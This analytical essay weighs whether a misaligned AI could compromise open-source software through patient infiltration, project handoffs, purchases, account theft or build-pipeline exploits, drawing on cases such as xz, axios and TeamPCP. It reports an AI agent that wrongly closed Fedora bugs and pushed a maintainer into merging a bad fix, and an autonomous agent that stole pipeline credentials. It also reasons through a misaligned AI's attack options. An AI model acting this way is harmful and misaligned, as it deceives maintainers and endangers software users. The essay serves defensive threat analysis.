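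An agent at Fedora did get its code accepted. On May 27, 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on testing Fedora, told the project's mailing lists that an AI agent seemed to be operating a contributor's account. The agent had assigned itself dozens of bug reports and closed others with unhelpful or wrong comments. It had also proposed an incorrect fix to Anaconda, Fedora's installer, and kept answering objections until the maintainer gave in and merged it. The Anaconda team later reversed that change, but It's FOSS reports that two related changes had already gone out in a release.

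It is still unclear who ran the agent. The account's owner wrote that someone had stolen his credentials and that he had since regained control. On Fedora's list, Williamson noticed that this message didn't read like the owner's earlier emails. He thought the owner might be telling the truth, might have run the agent himself all along, or might still be locked out while an attacker wrote in his name. Nothing Williamson had found by then looked "outright malicious".

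The account's age may not fully explain the agent's success. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) traces the account's activity back to at least 2016, but the agent used a separate GitHub account for Anaconda. Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team wrote that the agent had at first looked like an eager new contributor. Its replies were a bit strange but plausible, and it never ignored a question. Kolman added that an automated attempt at an xz-style attack might look very similar.

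Persistence and conduct therefore probably did more than length of service to get the Anaconda changes accepted. The year before, Fedora had adopted a policy that holds a human accountable for AI-assisted work and requires contributors to disclose their use of AI. The policy helps with honest contributors, but it can't do much about an account whose operator ignores it.

### Manufactured reputation

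People were faking reputations on GitHub well before agents could write good patches. The best-studied method is buying stars, which users give to projects they like and many developers treat as a sign of quality. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except star one project, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time.

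Hao He and colleagues found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on GitHub, then kept only the projects with a sudden surge of them, which left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts. About 90% of those repositories had since disappeared from the site, compared with 5% of a random sample, so the method was probably finding real abuse.

Very little of this abuse involved infiltrating trusted projects. Most of the deleted repositories seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, and only 229 of the 18,617 were linked to a package in a registry. The accounts also rarely opened pull requests or wrote comments, which He and colleagues describe as considerably harder to fake. This was true in 2024, but pull requests and comments are now much easier to fake.

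Bought stars may not persuade many developers. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) added stars to 100 randomly chosen packages out of 622 new Python packages. The 25 packages that received the most gained a median of 69 stars more than the untreated ones. Three months later, neither downloads nor contributions had risen detectably. A second experiment raised some packages' download counts from about 20 to 100 and also had no visible effect. These were small manipulations of obscure packages, and Shen and Sood point out that their experiments could not have detected a single important company adopting a bad package.

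*Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tricks, sorting abuse on GitHub into eight types in four classes: hijacking attention, faking authority, spam and manipulating reputation. Types that could help a false contributor include "reputation farming", in which an account comments on or approves work that others have already finished, and falsely listing a well-known developer as a co-author.

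Cheng and colleagues tested their detectors on 392 labelled examples (310 repositories and 82 accounts). The detectors scored above 89% for every type on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. The examples came from earlier research and published reports, so they don't show how common each type is. They also leave out the kind of false contributor that matters most here, one who sends in changes that maintainers want, as Kai Gritun and Jia Tan both did. Empty activity, which makes reputation farming recognisable, wouldn't identify such a contributor.

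Scoring contributors on the quality of their work has the same problem. *ARMS* (2025) proposes a reputation system based on seven security signals, including whether a contributor's earlier changes contained vulnerabilities. This could help a maintainer spot careless newcomers, but Jia Tan would probably have scored well for most of two years.

### What proof of identity would cost

If good work no longer shows good intentions, a project can try to find out more about the contributor. Any such check burdens honest people who need anonymity, such as a developer who writes anti-censorship software while living under a government that censors. The attack on Shambaugh gives maintainers another reason to want anonymity. A check may also fail against a real person who is paid to lend their name. American courts have convicted people who lent their identities to North Korean programmers seeking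 remote jobs.

Open-source projects are wary of the effort that proof of identity requires. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners about 11 possible responses to poor AI-written contributions. Only 39% thought their projects were likely to require verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member, which the researchers rated as high-effort, compared with 73% for stricter automated tests, which they rated as low-effort.

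**Limits on new accounts.** A project can refuse pull requests from very new accounts or cap how many a newcomer may have open. This takes maintainers almost no effort, and 58% of the practitioners were likely to use warning signs such as account age to select submissions for closer review. But such limits make it harder for newcomers to contribute. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but wrote less than 2% of the changes. A project that discourages them loses little code at first but may lose future maintainers.

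An anonymous contributor, or a person who has lent their name, can satisfy these limits by waiting. The limits would have slowed Kai Gritun considerably but hardly affected Jia Tan. They are weakest against the patient attacker this argument is about.

**Vouching.** In early 2026 the developer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system in which a project accepts contributions only from people whom a trusted member has vouched for. LWN also reported on a proposal called Fedora Verified, which would formally recognise contributors' status. Vouching takes up members' time and favours people who already know someone in the project. It accommodates anonymous contributors, because members can vouch for a pseudonymous contributor whose work they know.

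For the same reason, it offers little protection against a skilled impostor or a borrowed name. By the summer of 2022 Collin would surely have vouched for Jia Tan. Vouch also lets projects rely on one another's lists, which saves work, but one mistaken endorsement can then open many projects to an attacker. But a record of who vouched for whom makes members more careful, and it gives investigators a place to start once they have found an attacker.

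**Signing keys in person.** Debian has long asked people who want to become developers to get their cryptographic keys signed by existing developers, who traditionally meet them and check their identity documents. An AI agent can't attend such a meeting. But meeting in person requires travel and excludes people who live far from any existing developer. A contributor who is anonymous to the public might agree to show a passport to one or two trusted people, but someone in real danger might not. The check also wouldn't catch a person who has lent their name, because their passport would be genuine and their face would match it.

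The xz backdoor reached Debian through software from another project. Debian's identity check applied only to its own developers, so nobody at Debian had to meet that project's maintainer. Closing this gap would require a similar check at every project Debian depends on, including those maintained by one volunteer in their spare time.

**Legal identity checks.** A registry or hosting site could require government documents from anyone who publishes popular software. Someone would have to pay for the checks and protect the documents from theft, and people from some countries might be unable to pass. Participants at the government summit called identity the antithesis of the open-source community, so many volunteers would probably object. Contributors who need anonymity would have to trust the company holding their documents or leave.

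Someone paid to lend their name would pass an identity check, but the police could then find them. That might deter someone recruited in a country that would prosecute them. It would deter an intelligence agency much less, because the agency can use its own citizens or issue genuine documents under false names.

**Personhood credentials**, which Steven Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, would let someone prove they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential. A site could then limit each person to one account, but neither the site nor the issuer could connect that account with the person's activity elsewhere. Of the five checks, this one best suits a contributor who needs anonymity, provided they can obtain a credential safely. It would also prevent a banned person from simply opening another account.

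The difficult parts are setting up trustworthy issuers and treating people who lack the necessary documents fairly. The credential also proves only that a person exists. An attacker using a borrowed credential would pass, and the privacy protections would make it harder for investigators to trace the lender than under a legal identity check.

Even so, a limit of one account per person would make it harder to run many infiltrations at once, because fifty false contributors would require fifty real people. If each accepted $5,000, an invented figure, the total would be $250,000, only a twentieth of the $5 million or so estimated earlier for the agents' work. The risk of exposure would matter more, because any of the fifty could talk, make a mistake or ask for more money. If that raised each attempt's chance of exposing the whole campaign from 1% to 5%, the attacker's best odds in the earlier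 model would drop from 59% to 25%.

A government has officers who can manage recruits and keep them quiet, but a misaligned AI would have to find its recruits online, pay them with money whose source it could explain, and stop them from wondering who had hired them.

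## Taking over trusted projects: handoff, purchase and stolen accounts

Identity checks apply to strangers who are trying to earn trust. An attacker can instead take over a project that users already trust, which can be much faster than the 28 months or so that Jia Tan spent before publishing a backdoor. Calpad's author might give the library to an eager volunteer (a handoff), sell it (a purchase), or fall for a trick that gives away the npm login (an account theft). In each case the attacker can then publish releases to the library's existing users.

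The xz operation was a slow handoff. Premise 2, that human time and labour limited such operations, depends on whether attackers needed much of either.

### A handoff: event-stream

Event-stream is a JavaScript package for handling data that arrives a piece at a time. By 2018 its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer needed it and had stopped developing it. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, someone using the account right9ctrl won Tarr's trust with a series of useful contributions, and Tarr transferred the package to them. The process probably took weeks rather than months.

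Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* quotes a statement Tarr wrote after the discovery, in which he explained that right9ctrl had looked like someone trying to help. Sharing publishing rights with other contributors had been common among npm developers from the start, and Tarr cited a popular 2013 blog post that advised maintainers to give write access to anybody who sent a change. The attacker didn't need a long deception because maintainers at the time customarily gave access so readily.

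On September 9, 2018, the new maintainer released a version that pulled in a second package, flatmap-stream, which carried the malicious code. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code took effect only when a developer was building Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet. It then altered the wallet to steal the keys to accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash.

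*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues) reports that event-stream averaged about two million downloads a week. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) counts 8 million downloads before the discovery. Nearly all of them were useless to the attacker, who was targeting customers of one wallet, Copay. Copay's makers first believed that no public version contained the malicious code, then confirmed that several did. npm's account mentions no confirmed thefts.

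The narrow targeting probably helped the code stay hidden. It went unnoticed for two and a half months, until a user reported a strange-looking dependency on November 20, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*. Arvanitis and colleagues date the public warning to October 5, but Snyk's date fits better with npm's statement that it heard of the problem on November 26. Luck contributed to the discovery, as it did with xz. Developers had started looking because of an odd warning message in another programming tool.

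### A purchase: polyfill.io

Andrew Betts built polyfill.io in 2014 at Financial Times Labs. It supplied code that let old web browsers run newer features. A website included one line pointing to the polyfill.io domain, and each visitor's browser fetched the code from there, so whoever owned the domain could at any moment change the code visitors received. Cooldowns don't protect against this, because the website never installs a new version.

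In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought the domain and the project's GitHub account. Betts told website owners that month to remove the service immediately. Cloudflare, which helps websites deliver their pages, offered a safe replacement and warned that every site using the original now relied on Funnull.

Four months later, Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) reported that the domain was redirecting some mobile visitors to a betting site. The code ran only on certain devices at certain hours, and it did not run for anyone who seemed to be a site's administrator. Sansec also found that complaints on the project's GitHub page had quickly disappeared. Two days after the report, the domain's registrar suspended it.

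Estimates of the Polyfill.io attack's reach vary. Sansec's figure of 100,000 websites became the standard, but cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026) argues that it was only the maximum number of results a search tool displayed by default. cside, which sells protection against such attacks, counted more than 490,000. Censys' *Polyfill.io Supply Chain Attack* (2024) found 384,773 hosts (internet-connected servers) still pointing to the domain on July 2, including at least 182 with government addresses, but a count of hosts is not directly comparable to a count of websites.

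This reach let Funnull run code in visitors' browsers and read whatever the page could read, but it gave Funnull no control of the websites' servers. Researchers recovered only the code that redirected visitors. cside points out that nobody can rule out a more harmful version aimed at a few people, because the service could send different code to each visitor.

The redirects' earnings are unknown. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* links Funnull to over $200 million in losses reported by American victims, but those losses came from investment scams that used its infrastructure. The Treasury sanctioned the company and one of its administrators in May 2025. In March 2026 SecurityWeek reported evidence from the security firm Hudson Rock that Funnull was probably a front for an operation that also involved North Koreans. According to Hudson Rock's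 own site, Infostealers, the evidence came from an operative who had infected their own computer by downloading fake software.

The purchase required money instead of patience. It was also public, yet hundreds of thousands of sites kept the link after Betts's warning. Many still had it two years later, when cside cited a count of 61,593 pages. In late May 2026 the domain became active again under an unidentified owner, according to Trend Micro's *「polyfill.io問題」再燃に学ぶサプライチェーンセキュリティ* (2026), and browsers that loaded pages with the old link began asking visitors to log in. It is unclear whether the owner had changed.

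An attacker can thus keep some of its reach long after discovery if users don't act. But a purchase requires a willing seller and a payment, and the payment may lead investigators to the buyer. Criminals with a front company can buy a project more easily than a misaligned AI, which would have to obtain the money and probably a legal identity.

### A stolen account: axios

Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send and fetch data over the web, gets more than 100 million downloads a week. In March 2026, attackers took over the computer of its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces parts of Saayman's account of the attack.

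The deception lasted about two weeks. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and presumably fake profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. The attackers then held a video meeting that several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that some software was out of date, and the "update" he installed gave the attackers control of his computer and access to his npm login.

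The attackers published the first bad version at 00:21 UTC on March 31. Outsiders detected it by about 01:00. Users began reporting the compromise on GitHub, and the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. At 01:38 another axios collaborator drew attention to the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the bad versions at 03:15.

The malicious code installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux machines, which let the attackers search files and run further programs. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack to a financially motivated North Korean group that Google calls UNC1069. Trend Micro saw related activity in government, finance, healthcare and several other industries. Datadog, a security company, also had to clean up after the attack, which affected several components it maintains,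 according to Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise*. There is no confirmed count of victims or total of money stolen.

AWS attributes the axios hijack and the earlier hijack of chalk and debug to the same group, with medium confidence. It also links the group to typo-crypto, a little-used package that the group apparently used for practice in March 2025. The group seems to have come back after each discovery, so being caught did it little harm.

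The work was elaborate but cheap compared with xz. If five people had spent the whole two weeks on it, their labour would have cost about $38,000 at the salary assumed earlier, roughly a tenth of the middle estimates for xz. The group also reused and updated malware it already had, which spread the development cost over several attacks.

### The takeovers compared

| | xz | event-stream | polyfill.io | axios |
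|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of takeover | Slow handoff | Quick handoff | Purchase | Account theft |
| Time before malicious code went out | Almost 28 months | Probably weeks | At most four months after the sale | About two weeks |
| Reach | Potentially millions of servers | About 2 million downloads a week | 100,000 to 490,000 websites | Over 100 million downloads a week |
| Time from malicious code to discovery | 33 days | About ten weeks | At most four months | Under an hour |
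| Known yield | None | Altered several releases of one wallet; no confirmed thefts | Visitors sent to betting and adult sites; earnings unknown | Backdoors in many industries; total unknown |

These cases count against Premise 2 as a general claim about supply-chain attacks on trusted projects. Three of the four takeovers needed at most a few months, and human attackers carried them out without much patience. The premise is easier to defend as a claim about attackers who want to hold a trusted position for a long time before using it.

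The comparison also shows that a package's popularity matters little if the bad version is discovered quickly. The bad axios versions were available for just under three hours. At an even rate, axios gets about 1.7 million downloads in that time, and many of those would have been of older, safe versions. Event-stream was downloaded about a fiftieth as often as axios, but its bad version got at least four times as many downloads as the bad axios versions because it stayed available for weeks.

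### Why so many projects are exposed

A handoff is easiest when one tired person makes the decision, and much popular software depends on one person. Open Source Security (2025) found that about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects had a single maintainer. The number was unknown for another 4 million. Single maintainers are less common among popular packages, but about half of the 13,000 npm packages with over a million downloads a month had only one maintainer.

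Zimmermann and colleagues' *Small World with High Risks* (2019) found npm's packages so densely connected that one compromised maintainer account could affect thousands of packages. It recommended trusted maintainers and a vetting process for selected packages. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) found an average of 1.7 maintainers per package across 1.5 million packages, and warned that people who maintain many packages may not have time to keep them all secure.

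A million downloads a month is less than 1% of what axios gets, so most of these roughly 6,500 single-maintainer packages would give an attacker far less reach than axios would. But there are many more of them than the 20 prime projects in Nealon's study, and an attacker who only has to deceive someone for two weeks can try more targets.

Adding maintainers gives an attacker more accounts to steal, but also puts more people in a position to notice or object to a takeover. If each account with publishing rights has a 2% chance of falling to a deception, the attacker has a 2% chance of success against a project with one such account and almost a 10% chance against a project with five. But a second maintainer can object to a handoff or a sale, or notice that an account has been stolen. An axios collaborator raised the alarm while the attacker was using Saayman's account to delete warnings.

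Many projects have nobody paying attention to them. In *Weekend at Bernies*, Nesbitt (2026) examined 5,874 repositories behind the most heavily used packages on 16 package managers. Of these, 48.8% were active and 20.2% were dormant, with little development but at least one response to something in the past year. Another 12.1% were dead. Nesbitt counted a project as dead only if its owner had archived it, or if people had reported problems or proposed changes during the year and nobody with authority had acted. In the remaining 18.9%, nobody had asked for anything, so there was no way to tell whether anyone was paying attention.

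Among the dead and dormant packages, 1,414 had exactly one account with publishing rights. Dormant projects are better targets for a handoff than dead ones, because their maintainers still answer but may be glad of a reason to stop, as Tarr was. A dead project has nobody to agree to a handoff, though a thief who got into its account might go unnoticed for longer.

Money and exhaustion give maintainers reasons to hand over or sell their projects. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to meet security standards, about 60% of maintainers said they were unpaid, and about the same share had quit a project or considered quitting. Tidelift has an interest in this result, and people with grievances may be more likely to answer such a survey. Still, Haacked (2019), a programmer's blog, also described burnout as part of what went wrong with event-stream, and Lasse Collin's messages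 about xz described something similar.

### What AI did to maintainers' work in 2026

AI has added to this work because poor AI-written patches and bug reports take time to reject, and the bugs in good reports take time to fix. Nesbitt points out that almost nobody used to audit a small string-handling package from 2017, but pointing a model at one now takes almost no effort. Nesbitt thinks the number of people doing this is growing much faster than the number able to act on what they find. Across the critical packages, 110 published security warnings already had no fixed version to install.

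AI may also be taking away some of what maintainers got in return for their work. According to research described by LeadDev, developers used to read a package's documentation, ask questions in public and sometimes send a fix, which brought its maintainer reputation, consulting work or customers. AI agents choose and combine packages without doing any of this. The researchers conclude that widespread AI-assisted programming undermines open source under its traditional business models, even though it produces more software. This matters most for projects that earn money from attention, because a maintainer whose income has fallen has more reason to accept an offer like Funnull's.

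There is also evidence of relief for maintainers. OpenSSF says AI security reports have improved, and companies have put up money, including $12.5 million from AWS and other organisations to defend open source against AI-driven attacks. An AI agent can also now do much of the documentation, translation and user support that made Jia Tan so useful to Collin, so a maintainer who has one needs less help from strangers.

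This relief doesn't reach users of dead projects. Of the 391 dead projects that their owners had not archived, 243 had received at least one proposed change in the past year and accepted none. Nesbitt notes that some of those changes were finished security fixes. An agent can write such a fix in minutes, but users will not get it unless someone with publishing rights releases it. Most registries' policies for abandoned packages are designed for newcomers who want to take over the whole name, not just publish one fix. Pressure to fix old flaws could therefore lead to more handoffs to strangers, like the one at event-stream.

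Nobody has measured whether AI has left the average maintainer with more work or less. AI tools may well be a net gain for active projects with several maintainers. I expect dormant projects to gain less, because few people are willing to take responsibility for them.

### Deception instead of patience

AWS groups axios with xz as long campaigns in which the attacker builds up trust and then uses it once. That description fits xz better, because the axios attackers built up very little trust of their own. They spent two weeks persuading Saayman to attend a meeting, then used the trust he had earned over years.

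In 28 months an attacker could make about 60 such attempts one after another. If each had a 2% chance of success and failed attempts didn't warn other maintainers, the chance of at least one success would be 70%. The shorter delay also preserves more of the prize's value. In the earlier model, with *r* + *h* at 0.7, a two-week delay reduces that value by less than 3%, compared with about four fifths for a 2.4-year delay.

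So any advantage an AI attacker has here comes mainly from skill at deceiving people. The fake company used to deceive Saayman needed profiles, a plausible workspace and several apparent colleagues, all for one victim. Herley thought such laborious, tailored work would keep targeted attacks rare, but AI reduces the effort. Saayman compared his experience to an earlier UNC1069 campaign that Google had described as partly AI-enabled. AWS says attackers can now generate convincing maintainer identities and project histories in bulk.

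Better deception also helps attackers who attack a company directly, however. The same fake meeting can trick an employee at the target company, without any corrupted software, and UNC1069's earlier campaign was aimed at the cryptocurrency industry. AI that makes maintainers easier to fool presumably makes everyone else easier to fool too. Maintainers still stand out because deceiving just one can give an attacker access to thousands of systems.

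### How long a takeover lasts

Defenders of the original argument can reply that a stolen account gives quick access, but the theft tends to be discovered soon. The real owner is still around, colleagues know how the project normally behaves, and a release may arrive by an unusual path. Trend Micro notes that genuine axios 1.x releases go out through GitHub, whereas the attackers published with Saayman's npm login. A trusted insider has none of these problems. Jia Tan published releases, answered questions about them and explained away odd results for more than a year without arousing suspicion.

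But for most of that year, there was nothing to find. The xz backdoor went undetected for 33 days after its release, less than half as long as the code in event-stream, whose author had been a maintainer only briefly. How long malicious code goes undetected seems to depend at least as much on what it does as on how long its author has been trusted. Event-stream's code stayed dormant on almost every machine, while the axios backdoor contacted its control server every 60 seconds from every machine it infected.

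A long-lived release also gives an attacker who wants broad access only a limited advantage. The chalk and debug hijack put malicious code in at least 10% of cloud environments within two hours, so even unlimited time could have raised that share at most tenfold. The harder problem is using the access before defenders remove it. A human team with thousands of infected machines can examine only a few in an afternoon, but many AI agents working in parallel could examine far more. For quick takeovers, parallelism and speed therefore help an AI more than patience does.

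Patience is more useful to an attacker who wants to remain in particular systems. An insider can wait for an important occasion, or plant a flaw that looks like an honest mistake and keep the position even after someone fixes the flaw, whereas a thief loses the account as soon as anyone notices. This matters a great deal to a spy agency but little to a group like UNC1069, which can start on another maintainer the next week. A misaligned AI might prefer the insider's position but be unable to count on having two years to reach it. Stealing an account would be fast enough, but an investigation would begin within hours.

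## Build pipelines as a shortcut

All four takeovers above depended on deceiving or paying a person. An attacker can sometimes avoid that by targeting a project's build pipeline, which runs automatically, often with nobody watching.

### What a pipeline holds

Suppose Calpad's author sets up a pipeline that tests every proposed change and publishes each approved version. To publish, the pipeline needs a credential, a digital key that the registry accepts in place of a password. It may also sign each release so that users can check that it came from the project. To test proposed changes, it has to run code from strangers at any hour, before anyone has decided whether to trust that code. The author's laptop may hold the same credential, but it doesn't normally run code automatically when a stranger submits it.

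A well-configured pipeline runs strangers' code where it can't reach the credentials. In the many projects that get this wrong, a proposed change can steal a credential even if the maintainer would have rejected the change on sight.

The signature helps an attacker who publishes through a project's own pipelines. In July 2026, someone used the pipelines of AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages, to publish five malicious versions of its packages. All five had valid proof of origin because AsyncAPI's pipelines had built them. AsyncAPI explains in its post-mortem that the proof confirms where a release came from, not whether its code is safe.

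### From one stolen credential to the next

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one compromise leads to another. A malicious release collects credentials from the machines of developers who install it. Some of those developers publish packages of their own, so the attacker can use their credentials to corrupt those packages and collect more credentials from the people who install them.

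Let *R* be the average number of further projects an attacker compromises through each one. If 50 maintainers install a bad version and the attacker can use the credentials of 4% of them, *R* is 2. One project then leads to two more, those lead to four, and after five rounds the attacker has 63 in total. If *R* is below 1, the spread dies out, and the attacker ends up with an average of 1/(1 − *R*) projects for each one they started with, which is five when *R* is 0.8.

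Real projects vary much more than this, and one widely used tool can open more doors than hundreds of obscure ones.

### The TeamPCP campaign

Trivy, Aqua Security's popular open-source scanner for security flaws, was such a tool. Many companies run it inside their pipelines, so malicious code in Trivy runs next to their credentials.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole a credential from Trivy's pipeline in late February 2026. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On March 19 an attacker used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines to new code. Companies that hadn't updated anything then ran this code under an old version number, which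 a cooldown based on the version's age might not catch.

The Trivy team contained the attack in about three hours, although the malicious add-on remained available for about twelve. On March 22 the attacker returned, published further malicious copies of Trivy, and exposed Aqua's internal code.

The malicious code was labelled as a tool of TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua notes that the label could have been meant to mislead but finds the attribution plausible, and Google's analysts attribute the wider campaign to TeamPCP. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign from Trivy through npm, Aqua's internal code and the security company Checkmarx to PyPI. There it reached LiteLLM, which lets programs use many AI models through one interface, and Telnyx, a telephone toolkit. PyPI says a credential exposed through Trivy made both attacks possible.

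In May the campaign reached TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers got the project's own pipeline to publish their malicious code, without stealing an npm credential. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malicious code hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

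ARY News' *GitHub confirms internal breach caused by poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) traces the GitHub breach to the TanStack attack. That attack led to the compromise of a developer at Nx, whose toolkit attackers had also hijacked in 2025. A week after the TanStack attack, a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor, had infected a GitHub employee's device, giving intruders a way into the company that hosts much of the world's open-source code. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) reports that GitHub's findings were consistent with TeamPCP's claim to have taken about 3,800 internal repositories.

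| Date in 2026 | What the attackers corrupted | Time to discovery or removal | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 19 | Trivy and its pipeline add-ons | Contained in about 3 hours; one add-on available for about 12 | Over 1,000 business cloud environments across the campaign by early April |
| March 24 | LiteLLM | First report after 1 hour 19 minutes; blocked after 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 downloads |
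| March 27 | Telnyx | First report after 1 hour 45 minutes; blocked after 3 hours 42 minutes | Unknown |
| May 11 | TanStack | Detected after about 20 minutes | 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, published in six minutes |
| May 18 | Nx Console | Removed after 18 minutes | About 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories |

The count of 1,000 environments comes from the security company Mandiant, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). LiteLLM spread quickly partly because, by PyPI's estimate, 40% to 50% of installations fetched the newest version automatically.

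Defenders found each bad release within hours, yet the campaign lasted about three months because the stolen credentials outlasted the releases. The group could also profit from more access than it could use itself. Vanderlee and Carrera found that it sold stolen credentials or worked with extortion gangs. In one case, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026), a group called ShinyHunters stole and leaked about 340 GB of data from the European Commission's cloud systems. Because criminals can already share the work of using stolen access by selling it, having many AI agents is less of an advantage.

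Some victims limited the damage. Intruders reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, through TanStack and demanded a ransom. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that they got no further than its GitHub environment.

### Worms that publish themselves

TeamPCP's people directed much of the early campaign, but a program can carry out the same cycle alone. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of npm packages. When it found a maintainer's publishing credentials, it used them to release infected versions of that person's packages. A second version of the worm followed in November.

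The TanStack attack was part of a later series called Mini Shai-Hulud. *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (heise online) dates the start of the series to April 29, 2026, and reports that the security company Socket suspects TeamPCP. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that by the day after the attack on TanStack's 42 packages, trackers had counted at least 169 infected packages and 373 malicious versions on npm and PyPI.

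These worms spread widely through automation, with very little patience. They didn't need AI, since an ordinary program can search for credentials and publish packages. An AI agent might do better where a fixed program gets stuck. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) predicted a worm that would change its technique with each attack, making it harder to detect. The prediction drew on the compromise of Cline, an AI programming tool, in which an attacker installed an AI agent on about 4,000 machines but apparently gave it no instructions. But the predicted worm would have to run a language model somewhere, and its requests to that model could give investigators another way to trace it.

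### What many automated attempts add

The late-February theft at Trivy was one of a series of automated attacks. Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven repositories, including ones belonging to Microsoft and Datadog. Its profile described an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the agent looked for known types of pipeline mistake and tried to exploit them, using a different technique on each target. It broke into four to six of the seven, depending on the count.

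The agent persisted for hours. Its first four attempts against awesome-go, a popular list of programming resources, failed, but it stole a credential in a later attempt, within 18 hours of starting. At Trivy, it stole a credential on February 28 and used it 19 minutes later. It then deleted years of releases and left a boastful message, which made the theft obvious, and the Trivy team began replacing credentials.

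Aqua treats this theft as the first stage of the March attack, but that doesn't establish that hackerbot-claw's operator belonged to TeamPCP, because stolen credentials can be passed to someone else. Either way, one success among seven targets began a chain of compromises that reached the European Commission, and the attacker didn't need to know beforehand which target would lead to the most further access. Searching many targets is more valuable when a single success can spread this way.

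An attacker can make many attempts without making good ones. Most attempts in the six-account campaign described earlier failed. Wiz found that most successes yielded only temporary credentials, and that parts of the malicious code could rarely have worked because the attacker misunderstood GitHub's permissions. Many prominent projects stopped the campaign partly by requiring a maintainer's approval before their pipelines ran a newcomer's code. The campaign still produced dozens of compromises, including some thefts of cloud credentials. Hackerbot-claw did better with far fewer attempts, probably because it checked for a known weakness first and adapted when an attempt failed.

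On July 14, 2026, an attacker used rotating accounts to send 37 pull requests to one of AsyncAPI's repositories, according to Wiz (2026). Almost all proposed a fake charity page and served as cover for one that stole the credential of an administrative account. The affected packages together had more than three million downloads a week.

AsyncAPI's timeline suggests that the decoys mattered less than they first appear to. The attacker submitted the harmful proposal at 05:08 UTC and had the credential by 05:16, twelve minutes before maintainers noticed anything. The decoys then kept maintainers busy blocking accounts, but the flood of notifications had alerted them in the first place. A single proposal, opened and closed within minutes, might have gone unnoticed for longer.

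The maintainers found the harmful proposal at 06:09 but didn't revoke the credential until 08:40. All five malicious versions came out between those times. Faster revocation would have prevented them, but an attacker that works at machine speed can exploit even a much shorter delay.

### Speed instead of patience

Attacks on build pipelines support the parallelism half of the argument. An AI can check many projects at once, and each attempt can succeed within minutes. So, as with other quick attacks, the attacker loses less when the discovery of one attempt exposes others than it would in a slow infiltration.

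They weaken the claim about patience, because waiting mostly hurts the attacker. If owners replaced half of the still-valid stolen credentials each day, an attacker who waited a week would have less than 1% left. The project can also fix the flaw before the attacker uses it. The AsyncAPI attack worked only because the project hadn't yet accepted a fix that someone had already written.

Build pipelines offer little support for premise 4, that AI does not make the rival routes easier to the same degree. Breaking into a badly configured pipeline is direct exploitation, and it becomes a supply-chain compromise only when the attacker uses the pipeline to corrupt software. An AI that is good at finding such mistakes is probably good at finding them in other exposed systems, so it would make both routes easier. The difference is that one pipeline break-in can reach many more systems.

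For a misaligned AI, hijacking a pipeline has much the same appeal and drawback as stealing an account, since it is quick but conspicuous.

### Mistakes that platforms can fix

The main objection to relying on this route is that it exploits configuration mistakes, and a few companies can fix many of these for everyone. The mistakes are common. In March 2026 the security company Plerion (2026) copied pipeline settings it had judged vulnerable into test projects and could exploit 42 of the 47 it tested. But GitHub runs the pipelines that many projects use and also owns npm, so it can change the defaults.

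GitHub made several such changes in June 2026. By default, pipelines no longer fetch strangers' code in the settings that attackers most often exploited. Another change stops less trusted jobs from altering stored files that release jobs later use, which the TanStack attackers had relied on. High-impact npm accounts become read-only for 72 hours after someone changes their email address or uses a recovery code. Version 12 of npm's installation tool no longer runs packages' set-up scripts unless a developer approves them, so malicious code has fewer chances to run during installation.

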